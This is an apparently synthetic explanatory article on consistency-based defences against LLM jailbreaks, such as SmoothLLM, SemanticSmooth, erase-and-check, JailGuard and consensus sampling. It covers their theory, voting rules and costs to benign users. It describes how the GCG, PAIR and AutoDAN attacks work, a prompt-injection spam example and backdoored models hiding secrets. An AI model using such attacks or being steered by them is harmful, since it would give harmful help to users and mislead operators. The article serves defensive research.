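# Consistency-based defences against jailbreaks and their effect on answers to benign queries

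## What a consistency defence is and what it has to achieve

A consistency defence protects a language model against jailbreaks by checking whether the model behaves the same way across several responses. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give a harmful answer that it would refuse to give to a direct request. To get the responses, the defence alters the user's prompt and asks again, draws several responses to the same prompt, or puts the prompt to several models. It then uses the amount of agreement between the responses to decide whether the user gets an answer. Two early defences of this kind for chat models appeared within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023.

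### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model learns from a very large body of web text that includes malware, hate speech and instructions for crimes. Developers therefore train the model further so that it behaves acceptably, a step called alignment. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual methods. One uses human preferences between responses as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. In another, an AI system gives the feedback, based on a short list of written principles. After this training, the model tends to answer a harmful request with an apology and a refusal. However, the model has learned to refuse based on the text it sees, and adding the right text can make it comply.

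*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker's task as a search for a prompt P such that JB(LLM(P)) = 1. LLM(P) is the model's response, and JB is a judge, which is a rule or a second model that labels a response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test cases in which the search succeeds. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a successful attack as a failure of invariance, because the model no longer refuses even though only the surface of the prompt has changed and the harmful intent is the same.

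Jailbreaks come in two broad kinds, which Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) call token-level and prompt-level in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*.

A token-level attack adds a string of characters, usually meaningless to a human reader, to a harmful request. The best-known method is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). The attacker picks an opening phrase that the model would use if it were about to comply, and measures how likely the model is to produce it. The attacker then uses the model's gradients, which show how each possible token would change that probability, to choose replacement tokens in the added string, or suffix, and repeats this step many times. According to Robey and colleagues, the default version uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. GCG also needs access to the model's internals, though a suffix found on an open model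 sometimes works on a closed one. When Robey and colleagues replayed suffixes found on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, the attack success rate was 28.7% on GPT-3.5 and 5.6% on GPT-4.

A prompt-level attack is readable prose that supplies a pretext, such as a role to play or a fictional setting. In PAIR, a second language model writes such a prompt and keeps refining it, with no access to the target's internals. AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote and improves it with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best. (So AutoDAN is also a product of optimisation. What sets it apart from GCG is that the result reads as ordinary language.)

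The distinction matters when reading a defence's results. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, using 50 harmful instructions and no added defence. GCG succeeded on none of them, PAIR on 22% and AutoDAN on 76%. A defence could not have lowered GCG's success rate on this model, though results from one small model don't establish how well GCG works on others. Their survey also lists 116 distinct attacks, some of which enter through an agent's memory or tools without changing the user's prompt.

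### The founding idea

Consistency defences rest on a guess about wording: a jailbreak may depend on its exact text, while an ordinary request survives rewording.

For GCG the first half of the guess is well supported, because small changes to its suffixes usually stop them working. Robey and colleagues took suffixes that had jailbroken Vicuna in 98% of cases and Llama 2, another open model from 2023, in about half. When they randomly changed 10% of the characters in each suffix, the attack success rate fell below 1% for some of the kinds of change they tried.

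Cao and colleagues' defence treats a request as benign only if the model still answers it in most cases after part of the text is randomly deleted. They expected the model to refuse few benign requests under this treatment, but noted that a deletion can make a benign question unclear. "Do you like apples?" can become "Do you apples?", and if the model replies that the question is too unclear to answer, the reply will look like a refusal. They therefore allow a small share of refusals before the defence rejects a request.

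Readable jailbreaks are harder to defend against in this way. A pretext spread over several sentences still works when a few letters change, so a defence has to alter the parts of the prompt that carry its meaning. Ji and colleagues do this by having a language model paraphrase, translate or summarise the prompt. They argue that correcting spelling does little against PAIR, whose prompts contain few errors, while a summary may remove the fictional framing. Their example only partly supports this, because the summary drops the claim that crime is legal in the story's world but keeps the story and its character. Stronger rewriting also does more damage to benign prompts. Even their mild change of verb tense turns an instruction to write a film review into a sentence beginning "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer quite an instruction.

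Cao and colleagues also assume that the model already refuses the plain harmful request in most cases. Removing the disguise from a request helps only if the model then refuses it.

### From image labels to free text

The technique descends from work on image classifiers. An attacker can often alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the classifier nonetheless gives it the wrong label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a remedy in which the system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. In symbols, if f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

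$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration and drowns it out.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this gives a guarantee. If the noisy copies of x get the leading label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then no alteration smaller than

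$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the smoothed label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a split of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. For scale, an alteration of size 1 could change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness steps each, out of 255. The price was visible from the start. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier got 67% of unaltered images right at σ = 0.25 and only 44% at σ = 1.

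Three things change when the output is text.

A vote over text responses can't rely on counting identical outputs, because two refusals in different words are different strings, and so are two good answers to the same question. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, point out that when outputs are images or text, it is not obvious what robustness should mean. They define a distance between outputs and return a central one, with a guarantee that a small change in the input moves it only a little. Voting defences for chat models use a simpler method, in which a judge gives each response one of two labels, such as "refused" and "answered", and the vote is taken over the labels. The defence then depends on the judge's accuracy. For example, a model that replies to a garbled prompt by saying that the text makes no sense has neither refused nor been jailbroken. Cao and colleagues warn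 that a check for refusal phrases may count this reply as a refusal, while Robey and colleagues found that a similar keyword check counted such a reply as a successful jailbreak.

A vote over labels also settles less for a chat model than for an image classifier, whose whole output is the label. A majority for "answer" does not determine which text to send the user, or whether a response to an altered copy of the prompt still answers the user's original question.

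Finally, text has no natural equivalent of pixel noise. A photograph with mild noise still shows the same thing, whereas changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still lists the choice of a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" as an open problem. The noise is also small relative to the attack. In the Llama 2 attacks of Robey and colleagues, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 were the adversarial suffix. Changing a tenth of such a prompt cannot overwhelm an attack that makes up more than half of it. The defence works there because the suffix is brittle, so small changes stop it from working. That brittleness comes from how GCG produced the strings, and no theorem guarantees it. If an attacker finds a string that survives small changes, there is no longer a reason to expect the defence to work.

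### Two errors, and why each needs the other

A defended model can fail by answering a harmful query, or by failing a benign one, meaning a request that it ought to answer. Mia and colleagues set the outcomes out as a confusion matrix, the usual table for a yes-or-no test, and derive two rates from it:

- attack success rate = harmful queries that got harmful help ÷ all harmful queries
- over-refusal rate = benign queries that the model refused, in full or in part ÷ all benign queries

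The two rates come from separate sets of queries, so neither constrains the other. Robey and colleagues mention two trivial defences that illustrate this.

The first refuses everything, so its attack success rate is zero and its over-refusal rate is 100%. Real defences can behave this way on a test set. Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences on XSTest, a set of 250 benign and 200 harmful prompts, with two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the defences had an attack success rate of 0% on both models and refused every benign prompt. Their accuracy was 44.44% because 200 of the 450 prompts were harmful; if 90% of the prompts had been harmful, their accuracy would have been 90%. One of the two was Prompt Guard, a classifier that screens incoming prompts. The other, listed as "Robust Aligned", appears to be the random-deletion defence of Cao and colleagues. Its designers expected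 few benign refusals, so the result may be due to the settings or the implementation as much as the method. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this same defence let through 12% of PAIR attacks and 24% of CodeChameleon attacks, so refusing every benign prompt in a test set does not guarantee that a defence will refuse every jailbreak.

The second trivial defence scrambles every prompt completely before the model sees it, which destroys benign questions along with jailbreaks. The over-refusal rate can mislead here too, because a model that asks the user to rephrase has not clearly refused. Detecting this failure requires measuring response quality separately, by reading the answers and checking whether they are correct, complete and useful.

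Milder versions of this damage are easy to miss. In the Qwen3.5-4B tests, SmoothLLM (the voting defence of Robey and colleagues) raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 10.0% and lowered the average response-quality score on benign prompts from 67.3% to 45.5%. Refusing a tenth of the prompts could lower that average by at most ten points, so much of the loss must come from worse answers to the prompts that the model did answer.

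A defence should also be compared with the undefended model. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful help on 2.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts, which are direct requests, but on an average of 34% of test cases across the nine jailbreak methods. A 2% rate on direct requests is therefore almost no evidence that a defence works.

### Four requirements

Robey and colleagues proposed four properties that a defence against jailbreaks should have, and these are a reasonable starting point for judging one.

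Attack mitigation means that the defence reduces the success of the attack in question, both in experiments and in theory. The defence should also withstand adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against the defended system. These are much harder to stop than old jailbreaks.

Non-conservatism requires the model to keep "the ability to generate realistic text", which rules out the two trivial defences. Taken literally, this requirement is easy to meet, since a fluent answer to the wrong question is still realistic text. A better test would be whether the defended model's answers are as good as those of the undefended model.

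A defence is efficient if it avoids retraining and uses few additional queries. A voting defence that examines ten altered copies needs about ten responses where the undefended model needs one. Robey and colleagues consider this efficient, since smoothing for images takes hundreds or thousands of queries per input. Token counts, like error rates, need careful interpretation, because a defence can use fewer tokens by not answering. Prompt Guard did this in the Qwen3.5-4B tests, using 139 tokens per query against 2,286 for the undefended model.

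Compatibility means that the defence works with any model, including those that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. This favours wrappers, which sit around a model and leave it unchanged, over methods that train consistency into the model, even though trained models may need little overhead per query. The need for retraining is a drawback for most customers, who cannot retrain a model, but not necessarily for developers, who can. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, scores defences on effectiveness, overhead and preserved usefulness, but not separately on compatibility.

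The requirements conflict. Altering more of the prompt disrupts more attacks but also spoils more benign questions, and using more copies makes the vote less random but takes more computation. The list doesn't specify how to trade one requirement off against another.

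## How voting over altered copies works

A voting defence makes N altered copies of the user's prompt, generates a response to each, judges the responses, takes a vote and returns one response. Each step can be done in several ways.

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a benign instruction through part of their defence, with Vicuna as the model. The instruction was to write "a letter to a friend in all lowercase letters" urging the friend to vote, so a response that contains capitals fails, however well it reads. The instruction comes from InstructionFollow, a benchmark of 541 instructions with specific requirements.

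### Altering the prompt

SmoothLLM changes characters at random. A parameter q sets the percentage of characters to change, and the new characters come from a set of 100 printable ones. Robey and colleagues define three kinds of change:

- Insert picks q% of the characters and adds a random character after each.
- Swap picks q% of the characters and replaces each with a random one.
- Patch replaces one unbroken run of characters whose length is q% of the prompt.

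The changes can fall anywhere in the user's text, because the defence cannot detect whether there is an adversarial suffix or where it begins.

The letter instruction has 76 characters, so at q = 10% a swap changes seven of them. In about 60% of copies, at least one change falls in the word "lowercase", but usually only one does, so the model may still recognise the word. A seven-character patch touches "lowercase" in only about 21% of copies, but when it does, it replaces about four of the nine letters on average. A patch leaves the rest of the sentence intact, which may be why patches did less damage than the other changes on Robey and colleagues' benign benchmarks. Patches also stopped fewer GCG attacks when the defence used two copies.

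SemanticSmooth, the defence of Ji and colleagues, has a language model rewrite the prompt in one of seven ways. Three change individual words by correcting spelling and grammar, putting verbs into the past tense, or substituting synonyms. Another three summarise the prompt, paraphrase it, or translate it into French, though the model must still answer in English. The last converts the prompt to Markdown, a simple formatting language, and Ji and colleagues consider this the largest change. The defended model can do the rewriting itself. Because the model samples its output, the same type of rewrite gives a different copy each time.

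Correcting spelling works well against GCG because it changes much of the nonsense suffix. Changing verb tenses may do little, since such suffixes contain few verbs. On the letter instruction, a spelling check would mainly fix the slightly faulty grammar. Summarising is riskier because it can drop part of the request. Ji and colleagues' film-review prompt asks for a response in English and in lower case, but the summary keeps only the lower-case requirement.

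Correcting spelling can also remove information that a request depends on. If a user asks the model to list the spelling mistakes in a paragraph, a copy with corrected spelling has no mistakes left to list.

The best rewrite therefore depends on the prompt, and Ji and colleagues train a small network, called a policy, to choose. For each prompt x the policy π_θ gives a probability to each rewrite T. Training adjusts its parameters θ to maximise

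$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{attacks},\; T \sim \pi_\theta(x')}\big[-\text{JUDGE}(F(T(x')))\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{benign},\; T \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[\text{CORRECT}(F(T(x)))\big].$$

Here F is the language model. JUDGE is 1 if the model answered and −1 if it refused, and CORRECT is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first term rewards refusing jailbreaks and the second rewards answering benign prompts correctly. The reward scores one rewrite at a time rather than the whole vote, so training takes less compute. The policy learns from a sample of known attacks, so its choices may suit those attacks better than new ones.

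DR-Smoothing, a defence by Lin and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It first disrupts each copy with random changes to characters or words, then repairs it with one of the seven SemanticSmooth rewrites. The repair turns the copy back into normal prose before the model answers, because the model was trained on little garbled text and may respond to it unpredictably.

In the letter example, the disruption step changed or removed three words, including "all", and Vicuna wrote a conventional letter with capitals. The repaired copy asked for a message "using only lowercase letters", and the response began "hey there! i just wanted to remind you". Lin and colleagues count this as correct because it met the lower-case requirement. But the repair had also turned "letter" into "message", and the response reads like a text message. The benchmark doesn't measure this loss to a user who wanted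 a letter.

The repair might restore the attack. Lin and colleagues reply that disruption affects only a few words, while the repair works on the meaning of the whole prompt. Their examples support this only weakly. In the PAIR example, the pretext of a security expert at a technology company survives both steps, and Vicuna refuses anyway. In both of their harmful examples, Vicuna already refused the disrupted copy, so only the letter shows a benefit from the repair. Their comparison across many GCG attacks is better evidence, since adding the repair lowered the attack success rate on all three models they tested.

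### Generating and judging the responses

The model answers each copy separately, and SemanticSmooth also needs a rewrite for each copy. If the hardware can process the copies together, the user's wait grows much less than the computation does. Robey and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per prompt on Vicuna with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten.

A judge then gives each response one of two labels, and two kinds of judge are in use. A refusal judge asks whether the model declined to answer. A harm judge asks whether the response contains harmful content. For a harmful request they usually agree, since a response tends to be either a refusal or a jailbreak. For a benign request they come apart:

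| Response to one altered copy | Refusal judge | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful request | refused | harmless |
| Gives harmful instructions | answered | harmful |
| Writes the letter to a friend | answered | harmless |
| Refuses to write the letter | refused | harmless |

A vote over a harm judge's labels can't protect a benign user from a mistaken refusal, because the judge labels both a benign answer and a refusal as harmless. Suppose a user asks for a harmless letter, and the model refuses three of ten altered copies of the request. With a refusal judge, the vote is seven to three for answering, and the user receives one of the seven letters. With a harm judge, all ten responses count as harmless, and if the defence picks one at random, the user has a 30% chance of a refusal.

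The same difference affects the per-copy refusal probability α, which theoretical work on these defences relies on. This is the chance that the judge labels the response to one altered copy of a prompt as a refusal, or as harmless if the judge looks for harm. With a refusal judge, a good defence has a high α on harmful prompts and a low α on benign ones. With a harm judge, α should be close to 1 on both.

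Robey and colleagues define their judge, JB, as a harm judge, but they used different judges for different attacks in their tests. For GCG, they counted any response without a phrase from a fixed list as a jailbreak, which is in effect a refusal judge. For PAIR, they used Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful content, and for two other attacks they used GPT-4. "SmoothLLM" can therefore refer to defences that treat the same benign query quite differently. Ji and colleagues use GPT-3.5 as a refusal judge throughout. Lin and colleagues also use a refusal judge but allow it to be either a phrase list or a language model.

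Checking a response against the phrase list takes little compute but is crude. The list in the code that Robey and colleagues released has 13 entries, including "I'm just", "I cannot", "As an" and "Hello!", and a match anywhere in the response counts as a refusal. A letter that opens with "Hello!" or contains "I cannot wait to see you" would therefore count as a refusal. The check is also case-sensitive, and every phrase contains a capital letter, so a refusal entirely in lower case, such as "i'm sorry, but i can't help with that", would count as an answer.

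For closed models, Robey and colleagues used a longer list of refusal keywords, which includes "legally" and "creativity". A letter explaining who may legally vote would therefore count as a refusal.

These mistakes are hard to see in the attack results because the released code uses the same phrase list for the vote and for scoring the defence. If the judge mislabels a harmful response as a refusal, the defence may return that response, and it will count as a successful defence. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring the final responses with a different judge or by reading them.

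### Counting the votes

The formal definition of SmoothLLM has a threshold γ between 0 and 1. If Q₁, …, Q_N are the altered copies of a prompt P, the vote is

$$V = \mathbb{I}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{JB}\big(\text{LLM}(Q_j)\big) > \gamma\right],$$

where JB is 1 for a response that the judge labels a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The symbol 𝕀 means that V is 1 if the inequality in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The defence then returns LLM(Q) for some copy Q whose label agrees with the vote, meaning JB(LLM(Q)) = V.

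The default is γ = 1/2, so with ten copies, V is 1 only if at least six responses count as jailbreaks. A tie gives V = 0 in both this definition and the released code, and DR-Smoothing treats ties the same way. With two copies and a refusal judge, one refusal is therefore enough to stop a benign query. Ji and colleagues take the most common label but give no rule for ties.

If the judge checks for harm, V = 1 means that it labelled most of the responses harmful, and the defence then returns one of those. Image smoothing does not have this problem, because every label is a legitimate output. A developer with a reliable harm judge would have no reason to return a harmful response just because most of the responses were harmful, and could return a harmless one or a fixed refusal instead. The rule makes more sense with a judge that checks for refusals, because most users should get an answer.

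Changing γ also has different effects with the two judges. A higher γ requires more agreement before V can be 1. With a refusal judge, a smaller share of refusals is then enough to block a query, so over-refusal rises along with protection. With a harm judge, a higher γ has almost no effect on benign users, because their responses should all be harmless. How much the number of copies and the threshold can improve the chance of a correct vote depends on α.

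### Returning a response

SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth both pick a response at random from those that agree with the vote. Other implementations follow suit. For example, PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm* uses a threshold of 0.5 and a random choice from the majority. (It also replaces a failed generation with an apology before judging, so a technical fault is likely to count as a vote to refuse.)

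The user therefore gets an answer to an altered copy of the question. Suppose all ten copies of the letter instruction produce a letter, but only four copies keep the lower-case requirement. The vote is ten to nothing for answering, which is the right decision, but the user has only a 40% chance of getting the letter they asked for. Using more copies can only reduce mistaken refusals. It would not raise that 40% chance, because the defence still picks one response at random and the share of good ones stays the same.

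This rule helps safety because the model never answers the prompt as the attacker wrote it. If the alteration has broken a jailbreak, the attacker receives a response to a broken version.

The alternative is to use the altered copies only to decide whether to answer. If the vote favours answering, the model responds to the original prompt, which requires generating one more response. A benign user then gets the same answer the undefended model would give, so the alteration can harm them only by causing a refusal.

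If a defence answers the original prompt after the vote, the vote is the only protection against a jailbreak. A defence that detects refusals with a list of phrases may count a complaint that the text makes no sense as an answer. If most copies of a jailbreak get such a reply, the defence then sends the original jailbreak to the model intact. A defence that returns one of the replies to the copies instead gives the attacker only a useless sentence.

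Robey and colleagues tried a rule of this kind to improve answers to benign queries. They raised γ to (N−1)/N, so that V is 1 only if all N responses count as jailbreaks. If V = 0, the defence returns LLM(P), the response to the unaltered prompt.

Taken literally, this rule removes the protection. Suppose a GCG suffix jailbreaks the undefended model, and random changes disable it in nine copies out of ten. The nine refusals give V = 0, so the model answers the unaltered attack prompt. If the suffix survives in all ten copies, V = 1 and the defence returns one of the ten harmful responses. In both cases the attacker gets roughly what the undefended model would have given, so the defence should hardly change the attack success rate.

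The published results are quite different. On Vicuna, with ten copies and q = 5%, GCG succeeded in 58% of cases without a defence and in none with the raised threshold. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 43%. These numbers are close to those for ordinary SmoothLLM, so the defence tested probably didn't follow the rule as written. The released code doesn't resolve this, because it only includes a version with a threshold of 0.5, which returns a random response from the majority.

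Robey and colleagues also report that the raised-threshold version followed benign instructions as well as the undefended model at every value of q. We would expect this if the judge labelled benign responses harmless and the defence then answered the original prompt. The attack and benign results could both be correct if the attack tests returned responses to altered copies and the benign tests returned responses to the original prompt, but then no single system achieved both. Without code for this version, the results are poor evidence that a defence can keep SmoothLLM's protection without making benign answers worse.

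A workable rule needs the opposite condition. It uses a refusal judge to check the responses to the altered copies, answers the original prompt if enough of them are answers, and refuses otherwise. DR-Smoothing comes close to this. It accepts the query if more than half of the responses are answers, and otherwise returns one of the refusals at random. When the query is accepted, Lin and colleagues' formula returns LLM(G), which they describe as the response to "the original question G".

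Lin and colleagues define G as the attacker's underlying request, such as a plain question about building a bomb, and write the jailbreak as P = Attack(G). The difficulty is that a deployed system receives only P and can't recover G from it. This makes no difference for a benign user, because P and G are the same and the instruction about the letter reaches the model unaltered.

For a jailbreak the difference is large. If the vote wrongly accepts the query, a response to P would probably be harmful, whereas a response to G would probably be a refusal, because an aligned model refuses most plain harmful requests. A test program usually has the list of plain requests, so it could follow the formula literally and make the defence look safer than any deployed version could be. The sensible reading is that G in this formula means the prompt as received. Lin and colleagues define defence success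 in their theory by the vote, which doesn't depend on G. To check their attack results, a reader would need to know whether those are also based on the vote, or on the returned text instead.

### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check replaces the majority vote with a stricter rule and judges prompts instead of responses. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) systematically delete tokens from the prompt and run a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the defence treats the prompt as harmful. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt.

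Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a plain harmful request. If the defence deletes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, then one of the shortened versions is the plain request. If the filter flags that request, the attack fails, whatever the suffix was.

The number of checks depends on where the added tokens might be. For a prompt of 40 tokens and d = 20:

- If the attack can only be a suffix, the defence needs 21 checks.
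- If the attack can be one unbroken block anywhere in the prompt, it needs about 600.
- If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, it has to try every subset of up to 20 tokens, which means more than 600 billion checks.

Kumar and colleagues know of no existing attack that scatters its tokens this way. They also offer faster versions that lack the guarantee. One checks a random subset of the shortened prompts, and two others search for the deletions that make the prompt look most harmful to the filter.

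Kumar and colleagues built the filter in two ways. One version asks Llama 2 to classify the text and flags it unless the reply contains a phrase such as "Not harmful", so an unclear reply counts against the prompt. SmoothLLM's phrase list does the opposite and counts an unclear reply as an answer. The other version uses DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained on harmful and safe prompts. The training data included shortened safe prompts, because a fragment of a safe sentence can look suspicious. For instance, an instruction to kill a process on a server becomes an instruction to kill if its last few words are removed.

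Since one flag is enough, every additional check adds a chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging a safe prompt, 21 checks would flag 19% of safe prompts. In practice, the fragments overlap and the filter's errors are not independent. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 deletions from the end, Kumar and colleagues found the defence flagged only 3% of safe prompts.

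The letter instruction should pass. Erase-and-check shortens it from the end, removing first the request to vote and then the lower-case requirement, and none of the fragments is harmful. The model then sees the full, unaltered instruction, so erase-and-check can hurt a benign user only by refusing. One of Lin and colleagues' results is therefore puzzling, because erase-and-check lowered Vicuna's accuracy on InstructionFollow from 38.1% to 19.3% in their tests. Either the filter refused about half of the instructions that Vicuna would otherwise have followed, or their implementation did something other than filter.

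### Disagreement as the alarm

A majority vote averages out disagreement between responses, but that disagreement can also be used to detect attacks. Like SmoothLLM, *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relies on the observation that attacks are fragile. It judges that a prompt is probably an attack if small changes to it lead to very different responses.

JailGuard alters the prompt N times and gets the responses, as a voting defence does, but then compares the responses with one another:

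1. It converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity S_ij between each pair of vectors.
2. For each response i, it divides the similarities by their total, which gives a list Q_i that adds up to 1 and shows how close that response is to each of the others.
3. It compares every two lists with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions: $D_{ij} = \sum_x Q_i(x)\log\frac{Q_i(x)}{Q_j(x)}$.
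4. If any D_ij reaches a threshold θ, it reports an attack.

For example, if two of three responses are alike (similarity 0.9) and the third differs from both (similarity 0.3), the divergence between the two similar responses is about 0.005, while the divergence from the first response to the third is about 0.51. Zhang and colleagues set θ at 0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5, so the third response alone would trigger the alarm.

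One differing response out of ten can therefore block a query that would have passed a majority vote. If an attack fails on every copy, however, the responses are all similar refusals, so their divergence is low. JailGuard therefore reports an attack whenever every response contains a refusal phrase. This rule also flags benign queries that the model refuses on every copy.

By comparing responses, JailGuard can look for attacks that neither a refusal judge nor a harm judge would detect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an application asks a model whether a message is spam. The message is a lottery scam, but the attacker has added an instruction that diverts the model to other text, so it replies "Not spam". This reply is neither a refusal nor harmful in itself. But if altering the prompt breaks the added instruction, some copies get the correct answer and the responses differ.

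The letter is a harder case for this method than for a vote. Ten good letters to a friend can differ in tone, length and argument, so the threshold has to allow for this. If one altered copy is so garbled that the model asks what the user meant, that response alone may be different enough to count as an attack, whereas it would not affect a vote with a refusal judge.

A jailbreak that still works after every alteration defeats both methods. The responses are all harmful and similar, so the vote is unanimous for answering and there is no disagreement to detect.

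## Consistency across models, inside the model and in training

Some consistency defences check for agreement between several models, or between internal states of one model, without changing the wording of the prompt. Others train the model to behave consistently, so that no check is needed when a user asks a question.

### Agreement between models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider an operator who has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which. Each model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Consensus sampling works as follows:

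1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response y to the user's prompt.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Sort these probabilities from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$, and accept y with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}.$$

4. If y is rejected, try again, up to R times in total. If all R attempts fail, abstain.

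For example, if three models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 to a response and s = 2, the chance of acceptance is 0.025 ÷ 0.03, or 83%. If the third probability is 0.40 instead, the chance falls to 17%. A response that is much more probable under one model than under the others will rarely reach the user. The method needs no judge because it doesn't examine the response's content.

The guarantee covers any set U of unsafe responses, even one that nobody has defined. The probability of returning a response from U is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If the two safest models produce harmful text 0.1% of the time and R = 4, the system does so at most 0.4% of the time, whatever the third model does.

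The guarantee is relative, which limits its usefulness against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes even the two safest models comply 30% of the time, the bound is 120%, which guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a particular model, because some jailbreaks work on many models.

The safe models must also overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to the same responses. The method abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, where

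$$Z = \sum_y \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

Z is large only if some responses are fairly likely even under the models that give them the lowest probability. With three models, two of which are safe and overlap by 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R, or about 35% for R = 10.

The overlap may be far smaller for long answers, because two models can each write a good letter to a friend and still assign almost no probability to each other's exact words. Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap can shrink exponentially with output length, whereas for a yes-or-no answer it is the same as agreement. A benign user who asks for a letter may therefore get nothing, even though every model would have written one. A vote over refusal labels doesn't have this problem, since ten different letters all count as answers.

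Two experiments tested consensus sampling, neither with jailbreaks or benign text queries. The first used strings of 64 random bits, where an unsafe source hid a secret in some of the bits. The second used 30 image prompts and Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4.

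The two ordinary sources were the same model sampled twice, so their overlap was perfect. Even then, the formula gives an abstention rate of 50% at R = 1 and 6% at R = 4, which fits the results. Two independently trained models would overlap less and abstain more. Every model also has to score each candidate, and a provider's paid interface may not return the probabilities this requires.

*Reliable Consensus Sampling*, a variant from December 2025, never abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a fallback for when all R candidates fail. The system keeps up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave each one, and returns the candidate with the largest total.

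The user now always gets a response, but the bound on risk gains a term, $(1-Z)^R\rho(U)$, where ρ(U) is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because Z is above zero. But if Z is tiny, as it may be for long text, $(1-Z)^R$ stays close to 1 for any practical R, and most responses come from the fallback.

The fallback can also favour the wrong candidate, because a malicious model can raise the total for its own response by giving it a probability of 1. In the image test at R = 4, about one prompt in 16 would need the fallback. In those cases, the rule as written would return the image with the hidden number about 59% of the time, where the original method would have returned nothing. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than consensus sampling at similar speed, but the image example shows that removing abstention can remove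 protection.

### Agreement between internal states

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden state for the user's prompt with those for three "safe variants" on the same topic. For a suspicious prompt, the variants might ask for a risk analysis, an explanation of a refusal, or a lawful alternative. The idea is that a successful jailbreak produces a hidden state unlike those of the safe variants.

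NeuroArmor first computes a safety direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states for safe and harmful prompts. It then measures disagreement mainly by the distance $|c(x) - \bar{c}|$, where $c(x)$ is the position of prompt $x$ along this direction and $\bar{c}$ is the average position of its safe variants.

Two other measures compare the angles of the states and how widely they are spread. A small classifier, trained on examples of normal values, flags unusual combinations. If the prompt isn't flagged, the model answers as usual. If the prompt is flagged, NeuroArmor edits the hidden state during generation. The edit either produces a refusal or, for a prompt that seems benign, steers the model towards a helpful and harmless reading.

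On 2,416 jailbreak prompts, NeuroArmor lowered the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, from 41.6% to 1.6%. This rate counts every response that wasn't blocked, harmful or not. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged to contain harmful content fell from 25.7% to 0.9%. Gemma-2-9B, another open model from 2024, showed a similar fall, from 30.8% to 1.3%. Jailbreaks spread over several turns were harder to stop, and in a separate set of these, 13.8% still got through on Llama-3 and 26.2% on Gemma-2.

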